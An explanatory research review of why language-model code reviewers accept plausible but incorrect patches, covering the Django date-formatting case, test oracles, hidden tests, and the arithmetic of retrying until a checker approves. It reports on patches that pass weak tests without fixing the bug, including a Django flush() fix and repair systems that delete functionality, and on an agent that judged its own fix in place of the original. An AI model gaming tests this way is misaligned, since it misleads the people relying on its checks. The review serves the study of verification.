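# Why model reviewers accept plausible but incorrect code that hidden tests reject

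## Two ways to judge a patch, by reading it and by running it

Code review means checking a proposed change to a program, called a patch, before it goes into use. People used to do all of this work, but language models now do much of it. They comment on the patches that developers submit, pick the best of several patches that other models have written, and supply the scores that coding models learn from. A *model reviewer* is a language model that judges code by reading it, without running the tests that grade it.

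The alternative is to run the code. Developers write tests, which are short programs that call the code on chosen inputs and check the results, and graders can hide some of these tests from the patch's author. Running code is more trouble than reading it, because each project must be installed with all the libraries it depends on. But the two methods often disagree, and the disagreement is most harmful when a reader approves code that is wrong.

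### A patch that reads well and crashes

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. Its date formatter takes a string of letters that each stand for part of a date, and `y` stands for the two-digit year. In 2020 a user reported, in Django's *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000*, that `y` gave the wrong output for early years. For the year 123, Django printed "3", while Python's own date library and PHP both print "23".

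Two researchers at Meta, Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave a language model two attempted fixes for this bug, which carries the label django-13670, and asked whether both would get the same test results. The first fix makes the method `y` return this:

```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

The second returns this, which is also what Django's own code does today:

```
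'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

The model tried the year 476. Python's built-in `format` function, given 476 and the code "04d", pads the number to four digits, "0476", and `[-2:]` then keeps the last two characters, "76". The second fix also gives "76", so the model answered that the two fixes were equivalent, which amounts to approving the first.

The first fix crashes. The reason is visible in Debian's *dateformat.py*, a copy of the file from a recent Django release:

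1. Python looks up the name `format`. It searches the method itself, then the file, and only then the built-in functions. (The class around `y` inherits a method called `format` as well, but under the scoping rules in the Python documentation's *A.3.1 Definitions and rules* a bare name inside a method does not reach it.)
2. The file defines its own `format` near the end, a small helper that takes a date and a string of format letters. Python calls that one and never gets as far as the built-in.
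3. The helper's first line, `df = DateFormat(value)`, wraps the value in a formatter object. The value should be a date and is the integer 476. Nothing fails yet, because the constructor stores whatever it receives.
4. The next line, `return df.format(format_string)`, treats "04d" as a string of date letters. The characters "0" and "4" have no meaning there and pass through as plain text. The "d" means the day of the month.
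5. To produce the day, the formatter looks up `.day` on the integer. Integers have no such attribute, so Python stops with an `AttributeError`, and the `[-2:]` never executes.

The format letter `y` used to misbehave on dates before the year 1000, but with the patch it crashes on every date, whether the year is 476 or 2020. Any test that formats even one date with `y` will expose the error.

The model could also have found the other `format` by reading, since it could open every file in the repository, including the tests, and that `format` is defined in the file the patch edits. When Ugare and Chandra changed the prompt to make the model write out each step of the execution, it looked up the definition and answered correctly. Such errors were a minority even with the looser prompt, under which the model answered correctly on 78% of a deliberately hard set of pairs.

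### Specifications, oracles and hidden tests

The *specification* states what the code must do. For django-13670 it is the bug report, which is incomplete, like most bug reports. It gives one worked example and a comparison with two other systems, so the reader has to infer the general rule. Ugare and Chandra point out that developers also make unwritten assumptions, such as that a year is always a positive number.

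A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a program's output on a given input is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The survey starts from the observation that researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but much less in determining what the program should do with them. This second task is the oracle problem. For example, a computer can easily feed Django ten thousand random dates, but where no formal specification exists, a person often has to check the outputs by hand.

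Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a partial function from sequences of test activities to true or false, meaning that it may give no verdict on some sequences. They compare it with an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*). In general, no oracle is both. A test suite is a partial oracle because it gives verdicts only on the inputs its writers thought of.

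On the same account, a practical test needs at least one stimulus to the program followed by at least one observation of its response. A model reviewer has no observation to work from, so it must predict what the program will do and then decide whether that behaviour is right. It can fail at either step. In the Django case, the reviewer correctly judged that "76" is the right output for 476 but wrongly predicted that the patch would produce it. Running the code removes the need to predict, and the test defines what counts as right, so the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A more skilled reviewer may predict behaviour better, but skill at reading will not reveal a requirement that appears only in a test the reviewer never sees.

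*Hidden tests* grade a patch, but neither its author nor its reviewer can see them. Their best-known source is SWE-bench, a benchmark made from bugs that developers had already fixed in twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests for each task. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check that a patch solves the reported problem. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the fix, so they check that a patch has not broken something else. A patch must pass both sets. For django-13670, the fail-to-pass test is `test_year_before_1000`, and the first fix fails it.

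"Hidden" tests in benchmarks of this kind are hidden from the model that writes the patch, but an experimenter may still show them to the model that reviews it, as Ugare and Chandra did. Even without seeing the test, a patch's author who learns that it failed and tries again has learned something about the test. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a final check as properly separate only if both the tests and their results stay hidden until someone has chosen the patch.

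### Plausible patches

The gap between passing tests and being correct became a research subject in automated program repair, a field in which programs were fixing other programs well before language models could. Its early systems used a method called generate-and-validate, which made many small changes to the faulty code, ran the test suite on each result, and kept whatever passed. One such system, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, which looked like an excellent result.

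Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch *plausible* if it produced correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite, and asked separately whether it was correct. GenProg had correct patches for 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 supposed repairs, no patch was even plausible, because some of the test scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code and ignored its output. Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Removing a feature can make the failing test pass if the tests barely exercise that feature.

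Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only delete code. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least matching GenProg on both counts. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using repaired scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, and it produced no patches.

A *plausible patch* is one that passes a given set of checks, whether or not it is correct. Adding hidden tests makes that set larger but not complete. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes another recent Django case. The `flush()` method of an output wrapper, which should push waiting text out to the screen, did nothing. A coding model added a flush inside `write()` instead, and `flush()` still did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks only that the underlying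 stream received a flush at some point, so the flushes from `write()` were enough to pass it. When Gao cleared the record after a write and then called `flush()`, no flush arrived. The patch also crashed on output objects that can write but not flush, which had worked before the change.

A reader would have had an advantage over the tests here, because the request was for `flush()` to work and the patch doesn't change `flush()`. A study that used the official tests as its answer key would count this patch as correct and a reviewer who rejected it as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the opposite error, in which hidden tests reject working patches. Most studies of model reviewers still rely on tests because having people judge thousands of patches costs too much, so "correct" in their results usually means "passed the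 hidden tests".

### What a model reviewer is, and what it sees

The simplest way to use a model as a reviewer is to give it a single prompt containing the issue, the patch, and perhaps the full text of the files that the patch changes, and ask for a verdict. The judge in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) answers yes or no, and in its fullest version proposes a correction whenever it answers no. The study then runs the correction and the original side by side and can overturn the verdict based on the result, so that system relies on running code as well as reading it.

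In *agentic review*, the model opens files and searches the repository over many steps before it answers. Ugare and Chandra allowed up to 100 steps and a command line, but they blocked access to the project's history and left its dependencies uninstalled so that the model could not run the project's code. The model could still run small scripts to check how Python behaves. In the Django case, such a script would have reinforced the model's mistake, because `format(476, "04d")` does return "0476" outside Django's file.

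A trained scorer gives a number instead of an argument. Its developers train a language model on patches with known test results until its score tracks the chance that a patch will pass. Ugare and Chandra cite SWE-RM, a 2025 system, as an example. Developers mostly use scorers to rank candidate patches or to reward a coding model during training, where nobody would read an explanation.

The form of the reviewer matters less than the information it is given. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a SWE-bench task includes the issue, the code, the developers' own fix (the reference fix, or "gold patch") and the new tests. An experimenter can show a reviewer any of these, and each one changes what the reviewer has to do.

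The issue and the first Django patch don't show that the file has its own `format`, but a reviewer given the whole file could see it. A reviewer who also has the reference fix can check whether the patch does the same thing. This is usually easier than judging whether the patch is right on its own, but it can mislead, because a correct patch need not resemble the reference. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their text from the developers' version, and some of them changed a different part of the program. Adding the tests gives the reviewer requirements that the issue may have left out, and the reviewer then only has to predict whether the patch will pass.

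We can't compare two accuracy figures for model reviewers without knowing what each reviewer saw. In Ugare and Chandra's trial on patches from a working coding agent, even the single-prompt reviewer saw the reference fix alongside the patch. Someone reviewing a new patch at work has no reference fix, so a high score in that trial is weak evidence that a model would review new patches well.

### Four outcomes and what to call them

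A reviewer approves or rejects, and the patch is correct or it isn't.

| | Patch is correct | Patch is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Reviewer rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The literature has no settled names for the two errors. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026), a "false positive" is an incorrect patch that the tool classifies as correct. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026), published the same month on the same task, it is a correct patch that the tool flags as bad. Both usages are valid because the studies choose different positive classes, correct patches in the first and incorrect patches in the second. "Precision" and "recall" therefore also differ in meaning between them. Research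 on bug-finding tools adds to the confusion, since a false positive in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) is a warning about code that has nothing wrong with it.

From here on, *false acceptance* means approving incorrect code and *false rejection* means rejecting correct code, even where a cited paper uses other terms. Barr and colleagues call the first a failure of soundness and the second a failure of completeness. False rejection wastes work, since someone has to look again or write another patch. False acceptance puts the bug into the program or, if the verdict is a training signal, rewards a model for writing it.

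The false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect patches that the reviewer approves. It is easy to confuse with the share of approved patches that are incorrect, which also depends on the mix of patches. Suppose a reviewer has a false-acceptance rate of 20% and approves 90% of correct patches. Given 100 incorrect patches and 100 correct ones, it approves 110, of which 20 (about 18%) are incorrect. Realistic collections contain more incorrect patches than correct ones, as *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings* notes. Given 900 incorrect patches and 100 correct ones, the same reviewer approves 270, of which 180 (two-thirds) are incorrect.

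## What follows in theory when a reviewer cannot run tests

A reviewer that never accepted an incorrect patch would give reliable approvals whatever mix of patches it received. Three theoretical arguments suggest that a reviewer that can't run the tests will accept some incorrect patches. The first is based on the limits of computation, the second on gaps in specifications, and the third on the fact that patch writers usually check their work before review. The arguments differ a good deal in how much they explain.

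### Undecidability

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way on every valid input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose we start a correct function with a line that runs another program, Q, and discards the result. The new function is equivalent to the original exactly when Q eventually stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Meeting a given specification is normally such a property.

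Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program correctly, but it doesn't follow that model reviewers make mistakes because their task is impossible. A reviewer can still be right about a particular program. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a proof can establish that a given program is correct even where no algorithm decides the question in general. The Django date patch, for example, crashes after a handful of steps that anyone can follow on paper.

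Even short code can be hard to judge. A ten-line loop can search for a counterexample to an open conjecture in number theory, and nobody can tell by reading the loop whether it will ever stop. Functions in bug fixes are rarely like that, so when a reviewer misjudges ten lines that format a date, it probably skipped a step.

The hidden tests also check only whether the patch gives the right results on certain inputs within a time limit. This is a much narrower question than equivalence, and it is decidable because anyone with the tests can run them. Full equivalence is undecidable, so Ugare and Chandra narrowed their task to identical test results.

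Undecidability limits tests as well as readers, so it can't explain why reviewers approve code that tests reject. Amrollahi and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to test suites and add a simpler limit. If a bug affects a share ε of inputs, the chance that *k* random tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^*k*. A thousand random tests will miss a bug that affects one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time.

### What the specification leaves open

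An incomplete specification limits a reviewer's accuracy regardless of its ability. Two projects with identical code could receive the same patch for the same bug report, which allows two behaviours. If one project's maintainers prefer the behaviour the patch implements and the other's prefer the alternative, the patch will pass the first project's hidden test and fail the second's. A reviewer that sees only the code, the report and the patch cannot tell the projects apart, so any verdict it gives to both will be wrong for one. If 70% of maintainers would choose the patch's behaviour, even a perfect reasoner can agree with the tests on only 70% of such patches.

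*SWE-Proof* (2026) asks models to fix real issues and prove their fixes correct. One issue concerns a routine in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that returns a list of thresholds for a classifier's scores. The leading threshold could exceed 1 even when the scores were probabilities. The bug report suggested clipping the thresholds to at most 1. The maintainers instead set the leading threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests check for that value, so a patch that follows the report's suggestion fails. The benchmark's designers wanted formal specifications that would guarantee the tested behaviour without revealing more than the public issue does, but they found that no specification can do both for a minority of issues.

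Sometimes tests require behavior that nobody deliberately chose. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), some tests required a program to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The specification left this open, and the reference program happened to accept them.

Most hidden tests need not have this defect. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If the specification calls for correct handling of all valid JSON, a common data format, then an unseen piece of JSON is a fair test, and a perfect reasoner would predict the result. But if the tests also demand YAML when the specification calls only for JSON and CSV, a reviewer cannot discover that requirement by reasoning about the patch.

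How often this matters depends on the tasks. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) compared two sets of tests written blind from the same review comments. The two sets agreed on 92.8% of assessments, so they disagreed on about 7% even without a model reviewer. The disagreements were concentrated in three groups of tasks with ambiguous comments. In one group, the comment left unclear whether a function may modify a list passed in by its caller.

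*TestJack* (2026) argues that what a prompt implies depends on the reader's background knowledge, so the gap also varies between reviewers. A reviewer familiar with scikit-learn's conventions might have guessed that its maintainers would choose infinity. A stronger model may therefore recover some unstated requirements, though by knowing more about the project rather than by reasoning better about the patch. An experimenter can remove the problem by supplying the missing requirement.

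Disagreements of this kind tend to count as false acceptances. A reviewer that approves everything the specification permits will never reject a patch for failing to meet an unstated requirement, so when the tests enforce one, the reviewer approves code that fails them. It is debatable whether the reviewer has then made a mistake. But the argument doesn't cover cases like the Django crash, because no reading of that bug report permits a crash.

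### Errors that survive the writer's own check

A coding model often rereads its patch, runs whatever tests it can see, and fixes the errors it finds before submitting. The errors that reach the reviewer are therefore disproportionately ones that are hard to find.

Suppose a writer produces 100 incorrect drafts, 80 with an obvious error and 20 with a subtle one. The reviewer approves 10% of the drafts with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors. It therefore approves 8 + 14 = 22 drafts, a false-acceptance rate of 22%. If the writer catches 60 of the obvious errors before submitting, 40 incorrect drafts remain. The reviewer approves 2 + 14 = 16 of them, a false-acceptance rate of 40%. The rate has nearly doubled, although the reviewer is as good as before. The writer's check was still worth doing, because 16 incorrect drafts get through instead of 22.

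This argument holds only if the writer and the reviewer tend to miss the same errors. A reviewer with different blind spots could catch what the writer overlooked. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) provides some evidence that blind spots overlap, though in mathematics rather than code. Of 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

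Iyengar measured how often the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, accept programs that a larger test suite rejects. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost in step with the model's ability. The study used tests rather than reviewers, but its results match the selection argument's prediction that a fixed check is less likely to catch the errors of better models.

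İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, tested 26 methods of selecting, checking or repairing programs after small models, of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, had written them. None beat simply submitting the first program that passed the visible tests. One reason was that the more competent models left almost no detectable errors among the programs that passed. Another was that on many hard tasks the models never produced a correct program to select.

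Iyengar's data offer a good reply to the selection argument. Nineteen scoring models rated mathematical answers by a large and a small version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed pass mark, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's for 16 of the 19 scorers. Iyengar then reset the pass mark for each writer so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the pattern disappeared. The large model's errors now passed more often for only 9 of the 19. Its answers had scored higher whether right or wrong, but its errors were no harder to tell apart from its own correct work. A reviewer that adjusts its strictness to the writer may therefore avoid some of the damage, but a test that can only pass or fail cannot make that adjustment.

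### How many approved patches are correct

Whatever the cause of false acceptances, a short formula shows how they combine with the mix of incoming patches. Let *p* be the share of patches that are correct before review, *t* the rate at which the reviewer accepts correct patches, and *f* its false-acceptance rate. A share *p·t* of all patches is correct and approved, and a share (1 − *p*)·*f* is incorrect and approved. The share of approved patches that are correct is therefore

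*p·t* / (*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, and Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the same expression to analyse imperfect checkers in general.

A hypothetical reviewer accepts 90% of correct patches (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.3). If a strong writer gets 70% of 1,000 patches right, the reviewer approves 630 correct patches and 90 incorrect ones, so 12.5% of its approvals are wrong. If a weaker writer gets 30% of 1,000 patches right, the reviewer approves 270 correct patches and 210 incorrect ones, so about 44% of its approvals are wrong.

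Equivalently, approval multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by *t/f*, which here is 3. The odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1 for the strong writer's patches and from 3:7 to 9:7 for the weak writer's. To make approvals of the weak writer's patches as reliable as those of the strong writer's, the reviewer would have to cut its false-acceptance rate from 30% to about 5.5% while still accepting 90% of correct patches.

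### Trying again until the reviewer approves

Having a weak writer retry until the reviewer approves a patch does not make the approved patch more likely to be correct. With the weak writer above, each fresh attempt has a 27% chance of being correct and approved, a 21% chance of being incorrect and approved, and a 52% chance of being rejected. A rejection starts the process again with the same chances, so the odds that an approved patch is correct are 27 to 21 in every round.

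| Attempts allowed | Approved and correct | Approved and incorrect | Nothing approved | Incorrect share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 52% | 44% |
| 2 | 41% | 32% | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 54% | 42% | 4% | 44% |
| no limit | 56% | 44% | 0% | 44% |

More attempts produce more approvals of both correct and incorrect patches, and the last column stays the same. With a perfect reviewer, five attempts would produce a correct patch 83% of the time, but with this reviewer the success rate can never rise above 56%. The weaker model therefore cannot, by retrying, match a model that gets 60% of patches right on its first attempt.

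Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They tested a common hope of the time, that weak models could match strong ones by sampling solutions until the tests passed. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of exercises, as the checker, and the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge whether the passing programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Many of the models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited retries. The models are now long out of date, and the checker was a weak test suite rather than a model reviewer, but the same algebra applies to both.

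This finding is compatible with Iyengar's, in which stronger models had the higher rates, because the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted programs that are incorrect, while Iyengar means the share of incorrect programs that the tests accept. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of programs right and a weak one 10%, and the tests accept 31% of the strong model's incorrect programs and 1.5% of the weak model's, as in Iyengar. If the tests also pass every correct program, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer incorrect programs, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

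### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the writer, that attempts are independent, and that *f* stays fixed. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and some of them, when wrong, make retrying worse.

When tasks differ in difficulty, as they usually do, retrying until the tests accept a program makes approvals less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama gets 87% of attempts right, while 42% are hard and it gets 13% right. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of incorrect ones. About 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second. The share rises because most easy tasks are finished after one round, so the retries go mainly to hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong.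 With unlimited retries, 28% of all accepted programs are wrong.

This is also why it can be better to stop generating attempts early. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of accepting an incorrect program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if the attempts cost nothing.

Attempts may not be independent either. In an extreme case, the writer resubmits the same patch. If the reviewer's verdicts vary randomly from one reading to the next, an incorrect patch with a 30% chance of approval each time has an 83% chance of being approved within five tries. Nearly every correct patch is also approved, so approval now multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by only 1.2 instead of 3. If the verdict is the same every time, resubmitting the patch has no effect.

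According to Iyengar, taking a majority vote among several reviewers improves reliability in the long run only if it raises *t* by a larger factor than *f*. On a set of competition maths problems, replacing one judge with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and success rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but it makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted when most judges make the same mistake.

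The most important exception concerns the assumption that *f* is fixed. A reviewer that gives a score can require a higher one before it approves, and extra attempts make this stricter standard practical. Suppose a higher pass mark leads our reviewer to accept only 30% of correct patches but just 2% of incorrect ones. The weak writer then needs almost ten attempts on average for an approval, compared with about two before, but only 13% of the approvals are wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that the eventual limit depends on how well the reviewer separates correct from incorrect work among its highest scores. They also prove that results from a small number of attempts generally can't predict that limit, and their experiments on school and competition mathematics support this.

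A stricter reviewer can leave fewer issues with an approved correct patch when there are few attempts to choose from. Iyengar tested a patch-scoring language model on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, 32.5% of patches were correct. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues with an approved correct patch to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. The scorer was also more lenient on easy issues, so a single *f* did not describe it well.

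Comparing attempts might also help a reviewer. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that a model can check its own answers better this way, since the places where they differ point to possible errors. In that case, *f* falls as attempts accumulate, and the ceiling rises. But *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that searches in which a checker picks the partial solutions worth continuing did better than plain repeated sampling when samples were few, and worse as the number grew.

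One can also raise *p* without changing the reviewer. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model invented practice problems related to one hard programming task, trained on them, and then attempted the task. With no checker, the share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points. The method outperformed the alternatives, including filtering the untrained model's attempts, at every checker strength in the study, and its lead was largest with the weakest checker. It did not help on tasks the model could almost never solve before this training.

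## Experiments on short programs with known answers

The rates at which a reviewer approves correct and incorrect code (*t* and *f* in the formulas above) are easiest to measure on short programs. The experimenter gives a model a description and a function, asks whether the function is correct, and runs tests to check the answer. The model sees the whole program, and the description usually fits in a paragraph, so mistakes are less likely to come from missing context than when a model reviews a patch to a large project.

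The early experiments found that most models approved too many incorrect programs. Recent ones mostly find that models reject too many correct programs, although some of that change comes from the choice of incorrect programs and from mistakes in the answer keys.

### Near-misses written by models

For *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), Gu, Li and colleagues collected incorrect programs that were not obviously broken. They had three families of code models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) write solutions to problems from three sources, and kept the incorrect solutions that passed a mild check. HumanEval solutions had to pass at least 10% of an extended test suite. Solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, had to finish within the time limit without crashing. Solutions for ODEX, which tests knowledge of Python libraries, only had to be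 valid Python under 500 characters long.

Gu and colleagues called the surviving programs counterfeits. In one problem, the program must check whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The counterfeit loops over `zip(s, s)`, which pairs each string with itself, so it answers "yes" for any non-empty list. A person would catch this quickly, and they say the same of many of their other counterfeits.

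The 12 test sets each contained 360 to 1,190 programs, with five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem. The open models judged each program ten times, reasoning step by step, and the majority verdict counted. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time.

On a balanced set, a model with 60% accuracy approves correct programs only 20 percentage points more often than counterfeits. If it approves 80% of the correct programs, for example, it also approves 60% of the counterfeits, and its approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1.3. Every model except GPT-4 leaned toward approval in this way, judging correct programs much more accurately than counterfeits. GPT-4 was about equally accurate on both, misjudging roughly 20% of each, so its approval multiplied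 the odds by about 4.

A model was hardly more accurate at checking solutions to problems it could usually solve than solutions to problems it usually couldn't.

### Eight models against test results

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, ran a similar experiment without a filter for near-misses. They used CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 Java and Python functions, and first checked its tests. They dropped 59 problems because the official solution failed the tests, and another 27 because a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value, passed them.

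Eight models then judged about 2,700 programs, written by people or by the same eight models. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the tests most often. In Java it approved 72% of the correct programs and 50% of the incorrect ones. In Python the figures were 46% and 35%. Its approval multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 1.4 in Java and 1.3 in Python, which is much worse than GPT-4's result in Gu and colleagues' study. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, approved 82% of correct Java programs and 79% of incorrect ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart.

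Some CoderEval functions rely on code that the judges couldn't see, but the judges did about as poorly on functions without outside dependencies, so the missing code doesn't explain the poor results. Crupi and colleagues checked a sample of false acceptances by hand and attributed 27% of them to ambiguous requirements.

GPT-4-turbo also rejected many correct programs, including 47% of the human-written Java solutions, all of which pass their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that models are biased against human code. Their measure overstates this bias because the human-written set contained no incorrect programs, so the only possible error was to reject a correct one. But GPT-4-turbo rejected only 28% of correct Java programs overall, so it does seem to have been stricter with the human-written ones.

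### Models that reject correct programs

By March 2026 the main complaint had reversed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* paired correct programs with buggy versions. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms with one known defect each). The bugs were mostly small planted changes, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. Five models judged each program under three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the verdict was "no".

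The table gives the rates for the first and third prompts.

| Reviewer and prompt | HumanEval: false acceptance | HumanEval: false rejection | MBPP: false acceptance | MBPP: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 2% | 26% | 4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, explain and fix | 0% | 73% | about 0% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 2% | 26% | 7% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explain and fix | 1% | 36% | 5% | 62% |
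| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 9% | 26% | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, explain and fix | 5% | 34% | 8% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, verdict only | 7% | 36% | 5% | 61% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, explain and fix | 5% | 49% | 4% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 17% | 57% | 4% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explain and fix | 6% | 84% | 2% | 88% |

Every model wrongly rejected far more programs than it wrongly approved, and the longer prompt widened the gap. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the longer prompt removed the last 4 false acceptances but added 77 false rejections. False acceptance was low except on QuixBugs, where Mistral approved 40% of the buggy programs and Gemini approved 22.5% when given the verdict-only prompt.

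The prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. GPT-4o doesn't reason privately before it answers, so the explanation can't have caused it to reject the program. The instruction to explain and repair any fault seems to have been enough to make it stricter.

Other wording has similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose between two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt, such as a remark that one came from an authority or was a refined version. For the same code, accuracy rose when the cue favoured the right answer and fell, often steeply, when it favoured the wrong one. An irrelevant distraction lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63% when it was choosing between unit tests.

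### Errors in the answer key

The false-rejection rates above are probably overestimates, because many of the "correct" programs have bugs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked whether the programs were correct.

The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different tasks, so one faulty "correct" program could count against a reviewer several times. Eight of the "correct" programs failed stronger tests, and they appeared in 46 pairs. Of the 528 distinct programs labeled buggy, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which reviewers were told in the prompt to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to a program with no known defect, so a reviewer that followed the instructions and approved them was marked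 wrong.

Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed these checks, then looked for further defects in programs labeled correct that reviewers had rejected. In all, 79 programs that had passed the first audit gave wrong results on valid inputs. In one task, the program must return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7, the official solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The main search for such defects confirmed 39 new ones, and a reviewer had already named the fault in 29 of them.

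The next table shows how the measured rates changed. Each cell gives the verdict-only prompt first and the explain-and-fix prompt second.

| Reviewers and answer key | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original key | 11.5%, 7.9% | 41.9%, 60.7% |
| Six current models, original key | 6.8%, 5.6% | 14.9%, 20.3% |
| Six current models, audited key | 1.0%, 0.8% | 10.6%, 16.0% |
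| Six current models, key corrected again | 1.0%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs, so the drop in false rejection from 42% to 15% comes from the newer models or from the settings that changed with them. Most of the remaining false rejections disappeared as the answer key improved. The last row may be slightly too favourable to the reviewers, since Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs they had rejected. Of the 79 defects, 29 occur only at numeric limits, such as when an integer is too large for its type. Counting programs with these defects as correct raises false rejection to 5.0% and 8.7%.

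The longer prompt still makes reviewers stricter, but only by a few percentage points, compared with 50 for GPT-4o. Reviewers now almost never accept incorrect versions of these programs.

Running the code added little for reviewers this accurate. When Farrag showed them what the program returned on the examples in its description, false rejection fell by 1.5 points and false acceptance by 0.5 on the audited key. A coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was allowed to run Python, approved none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and never ran the original.

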